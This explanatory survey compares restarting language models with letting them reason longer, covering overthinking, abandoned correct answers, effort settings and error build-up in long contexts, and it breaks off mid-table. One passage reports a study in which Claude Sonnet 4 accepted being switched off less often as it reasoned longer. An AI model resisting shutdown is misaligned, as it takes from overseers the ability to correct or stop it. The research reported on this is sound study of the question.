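# Fresh Restarts versus Longer Deliberation in Language Model Reasoning

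## What does it mean to restart a model rather than let it think longer?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work through hard problems by writing out their reasoning before they answer. Sometimes the reasoning goes wrong or stalls. The model can then keep writing, or the software running it can discard the reasoning and restart the model on the original problem. Both options use more computation, and it is not obvious which produces more correct answers. The same choice comes up with agents, which are models that run code, edit files or search the web over many steps, sometimes for hours.

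### How an early mistake stays in view

A model produces text one token (a short word or part of one) at a time. At each step it takes in its whole context, which is the user's question plus everything the model has written so far, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again. The k-th token therefore comes from the distribution $P(t_k \mid \text{question}, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$, which depends on the question and every token the model has already written.

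Because the model picks each token partly by chance, the same question can lead to quite different texts on different runs, which is why restarting is worth trying. Within a run, the model only adds text and never removes any. If line three of a solution contains a mistake, line three hundred still depends on it. The model may well write that line three was wrong, but line three remains among its inputs.

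### From chains of thought to reasoning models

The text a model writes before its answer is usually called a chain of thought, a name that comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). They put a few worked examples before each question, and large models wrote out their steps in the same way. In their illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model gave 27 when it answered at once, and the correct 9 when it wrote out the two calculations first. They also tested having models write a row of dots instead of the steps, which adds computation but no reasoning, and having them write the reasoning after the answer. Both variants did about as well as answering directly. The models (LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B) are long out of date, but the result suggests that a chain helps because of its content, not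 just its length. If so, wrong content may harm the answer.

Also in 2022, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues) sampled 40 chains per question and took the most common final answer. This raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Two later studies examined how best to use "test-time compute", the computation a model uses while answering. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled up to 10,000 separate attempts per problem. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared separate attempts with successive revisions on a PaLM 2 model, and found that revisions alone worked best for easy questions and a mix worked best for harder ones. Neither study used a model that had learned to reason at length. Such models arrived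 on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, with one attempt each, while the older GPT-4o solved 12%. o1's accuracy rose with the time it spent thinking, but taking the consensus of 64 attempts still raised its score to 83%, so longer thinking had not made repeated attempts redundant.

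OpenAI gave few details of the training. DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese developer, gave many more in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It used reinforcement learning to train a model named R1-Zero. For each question, it sampled 16 outputs, scored them on whether the final answer was correct and the format right, and adjusted the model to make outputs that scored above the group's average more likely. The score did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. During training, the model's reasoning chains grew to thousands of tokens, and its AIME accuracy with one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

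The model also began to interrupt its own reasoning. Working on the equation $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$, an intermediate version reached a fourth-degree polynomial by squaring, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait.", and went back to the original equation. The abandoned polynomial was still in the context and every later token depended on it, so this was not a fresh restart. Researchers disagree about how much such self-correction achieves. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites work on both sides, including an analysis by Kang and colleagues (2025) in which reflection mostly confirmed the answer the model already had.

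Users can partly control how long a model thinks. Some older Claude models accept a thinking budget, a number of tokens that Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes as "a target rather than a strict cap". Claude models numbered 4.7 and later reject thinking budgets. Users instead choose an effort level, from low to max, which Anthropic's *Effort* calls "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". For Claude Fable 5.2, a current model, *Effort* says that the "high" setting already gives most of the gain and that the maximum costs more, often for only a small improvement.

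### One equation, six ways to go on

Suppose a model is asked how many real numbers x satisfy $x^3 = 4x$, a problem current models solve easily. If it starts by dividing both sides by x, it gets $x^2 = 4$ and counts two solutions, 2 and −2. But dividing by x assumes that x is not zero, and zero is also a solution, so the correct count is three.

The model can continue. It might check its work and find that 2 cubed is 8, which is 4 times 2, and that −2 also works. Both solutions are genuine, so the check succeeds and the wrong count looks confirmed. Or it might write "what about x = 0?" and correct the mistake. Continuing corrects the count only if the model raises a question like this. Researchers can also suppress the marker that ends a model's thinking, which forces it to continue when it would have stopped. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues) describes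 this technique, which comes from Muennighoff and colleagues (2025).

A restart is a new attempt at the original problem that keeps nothing from the previous attempt. The model might move everything to one side, factor it as $x(x-2)(x+2)=0$ and find three solutions, or it might divide by x again. Restarting removes the bad text, but the model still samples from the same probabilities as before, so if nine attempts in ten begin with the division, about nine restarts in ten will too.

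In a partial restart, the software cuts the chain back to an earlier point, keeps the part before the cut (the prefix), and generates a new continuation from there. If the cut falls before the division, the model has a fresh chance to factor, but if it falls after, the error stays in the prefix and the model continues from it. A partial restart therefore needs a way to find the right place to cut and a prefix worth saving. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong chains from LaMDA 137B and judged 46% of them almost correct, with errors such as an arithmetic slip or one missing step. The other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence. Cutting back seems to suit the nearly correct chains, but not a chain that misread the question on its first line. The proportions are surely different for today's models.

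A reset clears the context but carries over a short text, such as a summary or a handoff note for the next session. The result then depends on what that text contains. Suppose the model has missed a solution by dividing by x. The note "Solutions are 2 and −2, still to do: count them" would pass the mistake on, while "Dividing by x may lose a case" would nearly solve the problem. Developers use resets mainly with agents, whose tasks can be too long for a single context.

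Compaction is similar to a reset, but the same session continues with a summary in place of the older part of the context. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives two reasons for it: keeping a long task inside the context window (the most text the model can take in) and keeping the active context small, "because response quality degrades as a conversation grows". OpenAI offers a version that starts automatically when the context passes a set size. In the equation example, compaction might shrink the derivation to "found x = ±2". This would remove the faulty step but keep its result, so the model would still be relying on the error, with less context that could reveal it.

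Finally, the software can launch several attempts at once without waiting for one to fail. If five parallel attempts at the equation return the answers 3, 2, 3, 3 and 2, a majority vote gives 3. If most of them had divided by x, the vote would have given 2. These options can be used together. Xia and colleagues note that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, combined parallel attempts with long chains of thought.

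### Measuring success

Accuracy is the share of problems on which the answer finally handed over is correct. Coverage, also written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, coverage is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a model that is right one time in five has 67% coverage after five attempts. In practice researchers make N attempts at a problem, count the C correct ones, and compute

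$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k},$$

which is one minus the chance that k attempts drawn from the N are all wrong. They then average over problems.

Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, can be very high while the accuracy of the selected answers stays low. Brown and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. As the number of attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of answers selected by majority voting or learned scoring models rose at best from 40.50% to 41.41%.

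A verifier can close this gap. It is anything that can tell a correct result from a wrong one, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for formal mathematics, but it has to check the right thing. A program that only substitutes proposed solutions into $x^3=4x$ would pass 2 and −2 even though 0 is missing. Test suites have the same weakness. Xia and colleagues cite work by Stroebl and colleagues (2024) in which programs passed their unit tests and then failed additional ones.

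To compare restarting with continuing, one must also give both methods the same amount of computation. The 2022 self-consistency result compared 40 chains with one. Snell and colleagues did match computation, but they measured it in whole answers and, as they acknowledge, left out the 2,048 samples per question used to judge difficulty. Their headline result, a reduction in computation of up to four times, therefore assumes that judging difficulty takes no computation.

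Matching token counts is harder on current commercial models. An effort level does not fix the number of tokens, so an experimenter has to count them afterwards. A hard output limit caps the number, but a reasoning chain that hits the limit may stop before it reaches an answer.

### Equal tokens, unequal cost

Most comparisons of restarting and longer thinking count generated tokens. This is a reasonable approximation, but a token late in a long chain takes more computation than an early one. In standard attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each new token to the earlier ones, the work per token grows in proportion to the length of the context, so a chain of n tokens needs roughly $n^2/2$ pairwise comparisons. One chain of 32,000 tokens needs about 512 million. Four separate chains of 8,000 tokens need about 32 million each, or 128 million in total, which is a quarter of the attention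 work for the same number of tokens.

Attention is only part of the bill, however. Brown and colleagues approximate the arithmetic operations for one token as

$$2\,(P + 2LDc),$$

where P is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, D the width of the list of numbers that represents each token, and c the length of the context. The P term is the same for every token. The table applies the formula to a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, ignoring the length of the question.

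| | One 32,000-token chain | Four 8,000-token chains |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Parameter work (trillion operations) | 512 | 512 |
| Attention work (trillion operations) | 268 | 67 |
| Total (trillion operations) | 780 | 579 |
| Steps in sequence, if the four run at once | 32,000 | 8,000 |

The long chain therefore takes about 35% more computation in total, rather than four times as much. The gap widens as the chains get longer, because attention makes up a growing share of the computation. For this model, it accounts for half the computation on a token once the context reaches about 30,500 tokens, and more than half after that. The gap narrows when the question is long. If every attempt has to read 100,000 tokens of source code first, even the attention computation for generating the answers differs by only about 12%, because each token in the short chains must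 also attend to the source code. Length would add less computation in models with more efficient forms of attention.

The last row of the table may matter more to someone waiting for an answer. The four chains can run side by side, but the long one can't be split up this way because each of its tokens depends on the one before. The stored data that attention needs grows in proportion to context length, so four chains running at once take about as much memory as the single long chain, while four run one after another need only a quarter as much at any moment. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) argues more generally that research on test-time compute has aimed to make the best use of computation rather than of the whole system that serves the model.

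Within a single answer, a customer who pays by the token pays the same for 32,000 generated tokens whether the model restarts or keeps thinking. Over a long session, the costs differ. Recent Claude models keep the thinking from earlier turns in the context, and Anthropic bills it as input, so an abandoned line of reasoning keeps costing money for as long as it stays there.

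## Does thinking longer make answers worse?

Extra reasoning costs money and may also make answers less accurate. Researchers use the word "overthinking" for three different problems. Sometimes they mean that a model already had its answer and generated thousands more tokens without changing it. Sometimes they mean that a model gets worse when someone forces it to keep reasoning after it would have stopped. And sometimes they mean that a model, without being forced to continue, reaches a right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one.

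If the extra reasoning is merely wasted, stopping earlier saves money but doesn't improve the answers. If the harm comes from forcing models to think longer, the remedy is to stop forcing them. But if models replace right answers with wrong ones even when they aren't forced to continue, letting a model finish can be worse than interrupting it. That would be a much stronger argument for stopping early or starting again.

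### Long answers and hard questions

Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, a pattern that Hu and colleagues report from several studies. This doesn't by itself show that longer reasoning causes errors, because models also write more when a problem is harder. Suppose a model spends 2,000 tokens on each easy problem and gets 90% of them right, and spends 10,000 on each hard problem and gets 40% right. Its long answers are then wrong six times as often as its short ones, even if every token helped.

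In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), Zhou, Ling and colleagues let R1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, reason freely on 560 AIME and MATH problems. It got 71.9% right when it wrote fewer than 4,000 tokens and 44.7% right when it wrote more than 12,000. They take this as evidence that models overthink even when they aren't forced to reason for longer. But they note that the long answers were mostly to the harder problems, so the same numbers would appear even if overthinking did not exist.

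Comparing long and short answers to the same question controls for difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) samples each question many times and finds that length hardly matters on questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. On questions it sometimes solves, accuracy is highest for answers about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter, and falls for answers longer or shorter than that. But length could still be a symptom of mistakes rather than their cause. A chain of reasoning that goes wrong early may run long because none of the later steps work out.

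Researchers can also control how long a model thinks, either by suppressing the marker that ends its thinking or by asking it to think more or less. This ensures that the question's difficulty doesn't determine the length, but the model may then behave in a way it never would without the intervention.

Researchers can also take one finished chain of reasoning, cut it at many points, and have the model answer from each prefix. Only the amount of reasoning differs between answers. This seems to be the best available test of reasoning that a model chose to do. But if researchers pick the best cut after seeing the results, the rest of the chain will look worse than it was.

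### How much of a chain is wasted

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, ran a large experiment of this kind on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The 963 questions included AIME and MATH problems, programming tasks, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. For each model and question, they sampled 16 chains, cut each chain roughly every 256 tokens, and generated 16 answers from each cut. They then found the earliest cut with the highest share of right answers.

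On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after the peak, ranging from 41.1% for GPT-OSS-20B to 74.4% for Qwen3-30B. Most of the later steps did not measurably raise or lower accuracy, so this extra thinking was largely wasted. The waste was greatest on MATH, the easiest set, where the models solved about 95% of the problems and 78.8% of their thinking came after the peak.

Thinking improved the models' accuracy. They averaged 36% correct when they had to answer without thinking and 72% with their complete chains of thought. On AIME, the figures were 13% and 67%.

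Removing the waste without also removing useful reasoning is hard because the best place to stop varies so much. Two chains from the same model on the same question differed by an average of 20 percentage points in the share that came after the peak. Guan and colleagues calculated what an ideal stopping rule could achieve if it were given the accuracy of the answers at every cut. It could match the accuracy of full thinking with about 14% of the tokens if it chose a stopping point for each chain, but would need 35% if it set one limit for all the chains on a question. They also tested three published stopping methods, which lack this accuracy data, and all three fell short of the ideal.

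### Forcing a model to go on

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made models continue each time they tried to stop, by suppressing the end marker and adding the word "Wait". They tested this on three sets of maths problems, using three small models (1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters) that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of R1.

Without added "Wait"s, the 1.5-billion-parameter model generated an average of 385 thinking tokens per GSM8K problem and got 82.2% right. When the added "Wait"s extended its thinking to 1,100 tokens, accuracy was 87.3%, but by 15,980 tokens it had fallen to 70.3%. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other models and problem sets, though by different amounts. On MATH, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained about 1.5 points and then dropped to 78.3%, about five points below its starting accuracy.

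Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. Imagine that answers are points on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve centred on $\mu_\pi$ with variance $\sigma_\pi^2$, and the reward for an answer follows another bell curve, centred on the right value $\mu_r$ with variance $\sigma_r^2$. Write $d = \mu_r - \mu_\pi$ for the distance between the centres and $s = \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_\pi^2$ for the total variance. The average reward is then

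$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2s}\right).$$

If the model's answers cluster away from the right value, spreading them out puts some of them near it and raises the average reward. The reward peaks when $s = d^2$. Beyond that, more and more answers land far from the right value and the reward falls. If the answers already centre on the right value, $d$ is zero and any extra spread lowers the reward.

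They claim that forced thinking mostly makes the answers more varied, so the early gains are an "illusion" and not better reasoning. To test this, they sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured the entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they vary more. On GSM8K, the entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as thinking increased from 385 to 6,136 tokens.

The answers do scatter, but this doesn't show that the scatter causes the drop in accuracy. A model that abandoned a sound answer after more reasoning would also give scattered answers. It is also hard to see why the early gain should count as an illusion, because accuracy here is the chance that a single sampled answer is right, and that chance rose by five points.

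They also compared forced thinking with separate attempts, giving the 1.5-billion-parameter model a budget of 16,000 tokens for each GSM8K problem. Spending the tokens on many short attempts and taking a majority vote raised accuracy by about 10 points over a single normal attempt, whereas spending them on one forced chain lowered it by about 12. This 22-point gap overstates the practical advantage of voting, because nobody has to spend the whole budget on one chain. Voting was about five points more accurate than a chain stopped at 1,100 tokens, and it used about fifteen times as many tokens.

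Zhou and colleagues applied the same forcing to two larger open models, R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 AIME problems. R1-32B's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. That drop is about half a problem, which is impossible with the one deterministic answer per problem they describe, unless they averaged over runs. On GPQA, R1-32B's accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, or about five questions out of 198. The decline at this size looks much milder than in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and accuracy rises over nearly all of the curve.

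Their more useful finding may be that the best length depends heavily on difficulty. Accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens on the easiest level of MATH problems and at about 7,500 on the hardest.

Prompting a model to reason for longer is gentler than suppressing its end marker, and its effect also depends on the question. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) tested models on questions that had an answer and questions that the given information left undetermined. When prompted for a direct answer, the models recognised undetermined questions 77.1% of the time. This rate fell steadily to 62.1% as the prompts called for more reasoning, while accuracy on the answerable questions stayed near 82%.

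### Questions built to distract

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where longer reasoning would make answers worse. One task begins with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", adds irrelevant statements about probabilities or snippets of Python code, and then asks how many fruits you have, which is always two. They also used logic grid puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who has which property.

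They varied length in two ways. First, they asked for a particular amount of thinking, either by including phrases such as "think harder" and a number of tokens in the prompt or by setting the effort level of OpenAI's models. Second, they did not specify a length, but sampled five answers per question and ranked them from shortest to longest. The table gives the results for the three models they describe most fully.

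| Task | Length set by | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with maths distractors | Researchers | Falls from near 100% to 85–90% | Stable | No clear fall |
| Counting, with maths distractors | Model | Similar fall | Slight fall | Falls from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Counting, with Python distractors | Researchers | Falls from near 100% to about 80% | Improves | No significant change |
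| Counting, with Python distractors | Model | Smaller fall | Mixed | No significant change |
| Logic grid puzzles | Researchers | Rises, falls, recovers | Mostly noise | Falls |
| Logic grid puzzles | Model | Falls | Falls | Falls most |

The Claude models grew more distracted by irrelevant material as they reasoned longer, and R1 had the steepest fall in the table, though only with the maths distractors. OpenAI's o-series models largely ignored such material but could be misled by a question's phrasing. When Gema and colleagues phrased a trivial question to resemble a famous puzzle such as the birthday paradox, o3 tended to apply the puzzle's elaborate solution. It did better when extra distractors made the resemblance harder to spot.

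In another task, Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from real data on their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, and the model relied mainly on them when it answered without reasoning. The longer it reasoned, the more it relied on sleep and stress, and the worse its predictions became. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely fixed this, which suggests that extra reasoning does harm when the model has nothing to check it against.

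On standard arithmetic sets, including GSM8K, the models in this study stayed accurate at every reasoning length. Ghosal and colleagues reported a seemingly conflicting result on the same problems, but they used much smaller models and far heavier forcing.

The table rows most relevant to restarting are those in which the model chose how long to reason, rather than having a length imposed on it. These rows compare answers to the same question, so question difficulty can't explain the differences, though an early mistake could still have made some chains long. Gema and colleagues read the shortest and longest chains on the grid puzzles. The short ones tended to work through the clues in order, while the long ones tended to try one hypothesis after another and keep doubting deductions already made. This pattern could arise because longer reasoning causes mistakes or because early mistakes lead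 to longer reasoning.

"Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" also tested whether models would accept being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for o3, from 72% to 76%, and hardly changed for R1. Most of the paper's other safety questions showed no clear trend. Still, a developer who tests a model's stated attitudes only with short reasoning could miss a shift like Sonnet 4's.

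### Right answers that models abandon

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured harm from freely chosen reasoning more directly. They let a model finish its chain, cut the chain after every step, and appended to each prefix a sentence beginning "Oh, I suddenly got the answer" to make the model answer immediately. When some prefix gave the right answer, they called the remaining reasoning verbose if the complete chain also gave the right answer, and harmful if it gave a wrong one.

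Most of the tests used models that reason about images, but some used two language models, Qwen3 and InternS1. Qwen3 reached a right answer and then finished with a wrong one on 22.1% of GPQA questions, and InternS1 did so on 20.3%. On AIME 2025 problems, the figure was 33.3% for both models. Qwen3 got 44.2% of the GPQA questions wrong in total, so in half of those cases it could have given the right answer earlier.

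Some of those right answers were surely luck. GPQA questions have four options, so four independent guesses will include the right one 68% of the time. A chain that switches between options is therefore quite likely to reach the right one at some point without good reason. Caldarella and colleagues reply that right answers get lost more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), the opposite of what guessing would produce. That is a fair point, though the open questions may also have been harder. Luck is a poor explanation on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. But all of Qwen3's AIME percentages are exact twelfths and all of InternS1's are exact eighteenths, so they are probably based on only a dozen or two problems, not the full 30.

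Guan and colleagues reduced the role of luck by generating 16 answers at each cut instead of one. Their models lost an average of 9.03 percentage points between the best cut and the end of the chain, with losses of 1.83 points on MATH and 16.98 on GPQA. These figures are still too high because the researchers chose the best cut after seeing the results. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly at each of 32 cuts, about the number in a chain of average length. With 16 answers per cut, the best cut would look about 25 points better than the last by chance alone. This bias disappears on questions the model always or never gets right, so the average bias must be much smaller than 25 points. When Guan and colleagues repeated the calculation with only 4 answers per cut, the apparent loss grew to 11.07 points, so it would presumably shrink below 9.03 with more than 16.

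To see how correct answers get lost, Zhou and colleagues read 80 cases in which R1-32B had a correct AIME answer at one forced length and a wrong one at a greater length. In 54 of them (67.5%), the model explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it. In one of these, it had correctly counted 220 arrangements, wrote that it should double-check, decided it had overcounted, and changed the answer to 198. In another 16 cases, it tried a second valid method and made a mistake, and in the last 10, the text had become repetitive and unfocused.

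The reported counts of how often this happens are not usable because they are inconsistent with the model's scores. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, the counts are 24 changes from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong, a net loss of 55 correct answers. But the model had only about 33 of the 60 problems right at 12,000 tokens, and it ended with nearly as many.

There is good evidence that models sometimes abandon right answers, but only weak evidence on how often they do. In the same chains, models also correct many wrong answers, and these gains are larger than the losses. Qwen3 scored 37.0% on GPQA without thinking and 55.8% with it.

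Stopping earlier therefore won't fix the problem unless the software can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Caldarella and colleagues tried a simple rule on the image models that ended the thinking once the answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% with a five-step cut-off and to 63.2% with a two-step cut-off. The stricter cut-off shortened the average chain from 17 steps to 5.

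### Effort settings on the models of 2026

The experiments that cut chains or suppress the end marker need access that developers of commercial models generally don't give outsiders. The closest substitute is to run the same tasks at different effort levels. This differs from adding "Wait" after a model has finished, because the developer has trained or tuned the model to work at each level.

On hard tasks, the strongest models mostly still gain. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 210 data-analysis tasks of the sort large companies have, and its October results include these scores, in per cent:

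| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | not offered |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | not offered |

Claude Opus 5.5 also improved with effort in *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgement. Most of its gain came between the high and extra-high settings, as its median output grew from 5,100 to 47,000 tokens, so its performance did not peak early and then decline. OpenAI's Astra model reached about the same level at its default setting with a median of 3,300 tokens, which suggests that it may take far more tokens for one model to reach a given level than for another.

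Averages can also hide losses on individual tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tracks eight models' results on each task in Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Every model failed some tasks at its highest effort level that it had solved at its lowest. When GPT-5.6 Sol's effort was raised from high to extra-high, it solved five more tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. Some losses like these would occur by chance even if effort made no difference. For example, a model with a 25% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 32% chance of failing four attempts in a row. Higher effort also changed how the agents approached the tasks, so the results don't isolate the effect of thinking longer.

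On other tasks, the extra effort was mostly wasted. Choosing the right dictionary sense of an English word is easy for current models. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), GPT-5.5 rose from 95.0% at low effort to 95.6% at extra-high, while Grok 4.3 fell from 93.1% to 92.9%. The much weaker GPT-5 Nano gained seven points. The 85 visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) are much harder. GPT-5.5 cost nearly a hundred times as much per puzzle at extra-high effort as with no reasoning, but its accuracy rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%. Claude Fable 5's accuracy did not improve with 31 times the spending. These models failed to pick out the right details in the image, and reasoning more about the wrong ones didn't help.

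The small declines on *Argo-Bench* may have other causes. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the drop from medium to high is only one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. Qwen 3.8 Max lost about four tasks, and it was the only model to run out of context window, which it did in 65 runs. Its window is shorter than the other models', and longer reasoning fills it sooner.

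## Does the text already in the context make a model worse?

Models fail more often on long tasks than on short ones, partly because a longer task gives the model more chances to make a mistake. The text that builds up in the context may also make each new step less reliable. That text may be too long or mostly irrelevant, or it may contain the model's own mistakes and habits, which the model then repeats. A clean context can only help with harm that comes from the old text, so it matters which of these causes is responsible.

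### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of getting all $n$ steps right is then $p^n$. At 99% accuracy per step, the model has about a 37% chance of getting 100 steps right. The calculation doesn't depend on the text in the context, so a model that started again would have the same chance.

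Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps a model can complete with probability $s$:

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% has an even chance of completing about 693. An improvement that would barely show on a short test can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long. When asked to look up and add long lists of numbers in a single turn, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432. By the same calculation, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps.

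The formula is too pessimistic if the model can repair its errors. Suppose it errs on 1% of steps but immediately catches nine in ten of its mistakes. Its effective error rate is then 0.1%, which raises its chance of getting through 100 steps from 37% to 90%. If mistakes stay fixable, the chance of success need not fall towards zero. A model that errs on 1% of steps, and has a 20% chance per step of fixing an existing mistake, will be in a correct state about 95% of the time however long it runs.

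The formula can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that a mistake on one step doesn't make the next mistake more likely.

### Planted mistakes in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested that assumption with a simple task. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. On each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its own previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

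The models came from the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and answered without thinking first. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, which could not happen if $p$ were constant.

To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, which they attribute to the longer context. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, and they call this additional drop self-conditioning.

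Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories with errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct, but still got worse as the share of wrong answers rose. This may be because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a transcript full of wrong sums is another wrong sum. If so, getting better at prediction would not prevent these errors.

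Thinking did protect the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy on turn 100 with thinking on stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations. The software also deleted the thinking from previous turns, and the models worked on each new turn without referring to their earlier answers. Thinking mode may therefore help partly because it gives the model something close to a fresh start on every turn. If so, the protection could be weaker in systems that keep old thinking in the context, as recent Claude models do.

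Models without this training still showed the effect when prompted to reason step by step. The planted errors were all in finished answers from earlier turns, so the experiment doesn't show that a reasoning model is unaffected by a mistake in the chain of thought it is still writing.

Keeping only the most recent turns in the context also helped. The fewer turns were kept, the longer Gemma3 12B stayed accurate. The task is especially well suited to this remedy because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. Telling models to recheck the total on every turn worked less well. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

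It is harder to tell how often self-conditioning occurs in real work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, looked like self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

### A wrong count that persists

The running-sum task gives a single score for looking up a number, adding it and remembering the total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored such abilities separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write how many records it had seen so far, add two numbers, and flag the record if its code had appeared before.

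Over 20 runs, the model never got the count wrong, and its sums did not become clearly less accurate. It did get worse at recognizing duplicates. The chance of a first mistake rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. The model missed repeats of codes from 150 or 300 records earlier and flagged new codes as repeats, but it did no worse on repeats from 5 or 40 records earlier. A long history seems to have hurt the part of the task that required searching it, but not the part that needed only the latest message.

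Serval then inserted irrelevant text before every record. This made the count wrong in all 20 runs, while the sums stayed about as accurate as before. Adding useful text, a list of the codes already seen, reduced mistakes about duplicates but also made the count wrong in every run.

Another experiment replaced the model's count with a number that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. When every later message stated the correct count, all 20 runs were right again within two steps. A single correction was much less reliable. Serval gave one to 15 runs that had gone wrong amid irrelevant text. Only 8 of them stayed right for at least five steps, and 4 of those later went wrong again.

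A wrong count can persist without any self-conditioning. The model correctly added one to its previous count each time, as the task required, so the earlier error carried forward. Clearing the context would not fix this error if the handoff note included the wrong count.

### Length and irrelevant text

Length is hard to test alone because any added text also has content. Serval cites experiments by Du and colleagues (2025) in which performance fell even when the padding was whitespace, or tokens the model could not attend to. Other results that look like effects of length have several possible causes. In *Context Is Not Comprehension*, Pan and Williams (2025) hid nested arithmetic problems inside stories of about 10,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved all the bare problems but only 55.3% of those hidden in stories. The stories were longer, but the model also had to work out which calculation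 each passage described and keep track of results that never appeared as numbers.

Irrelevant text can also change how long a model reasons. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models 400 olympiad-level maths problems, either alone or after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
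|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
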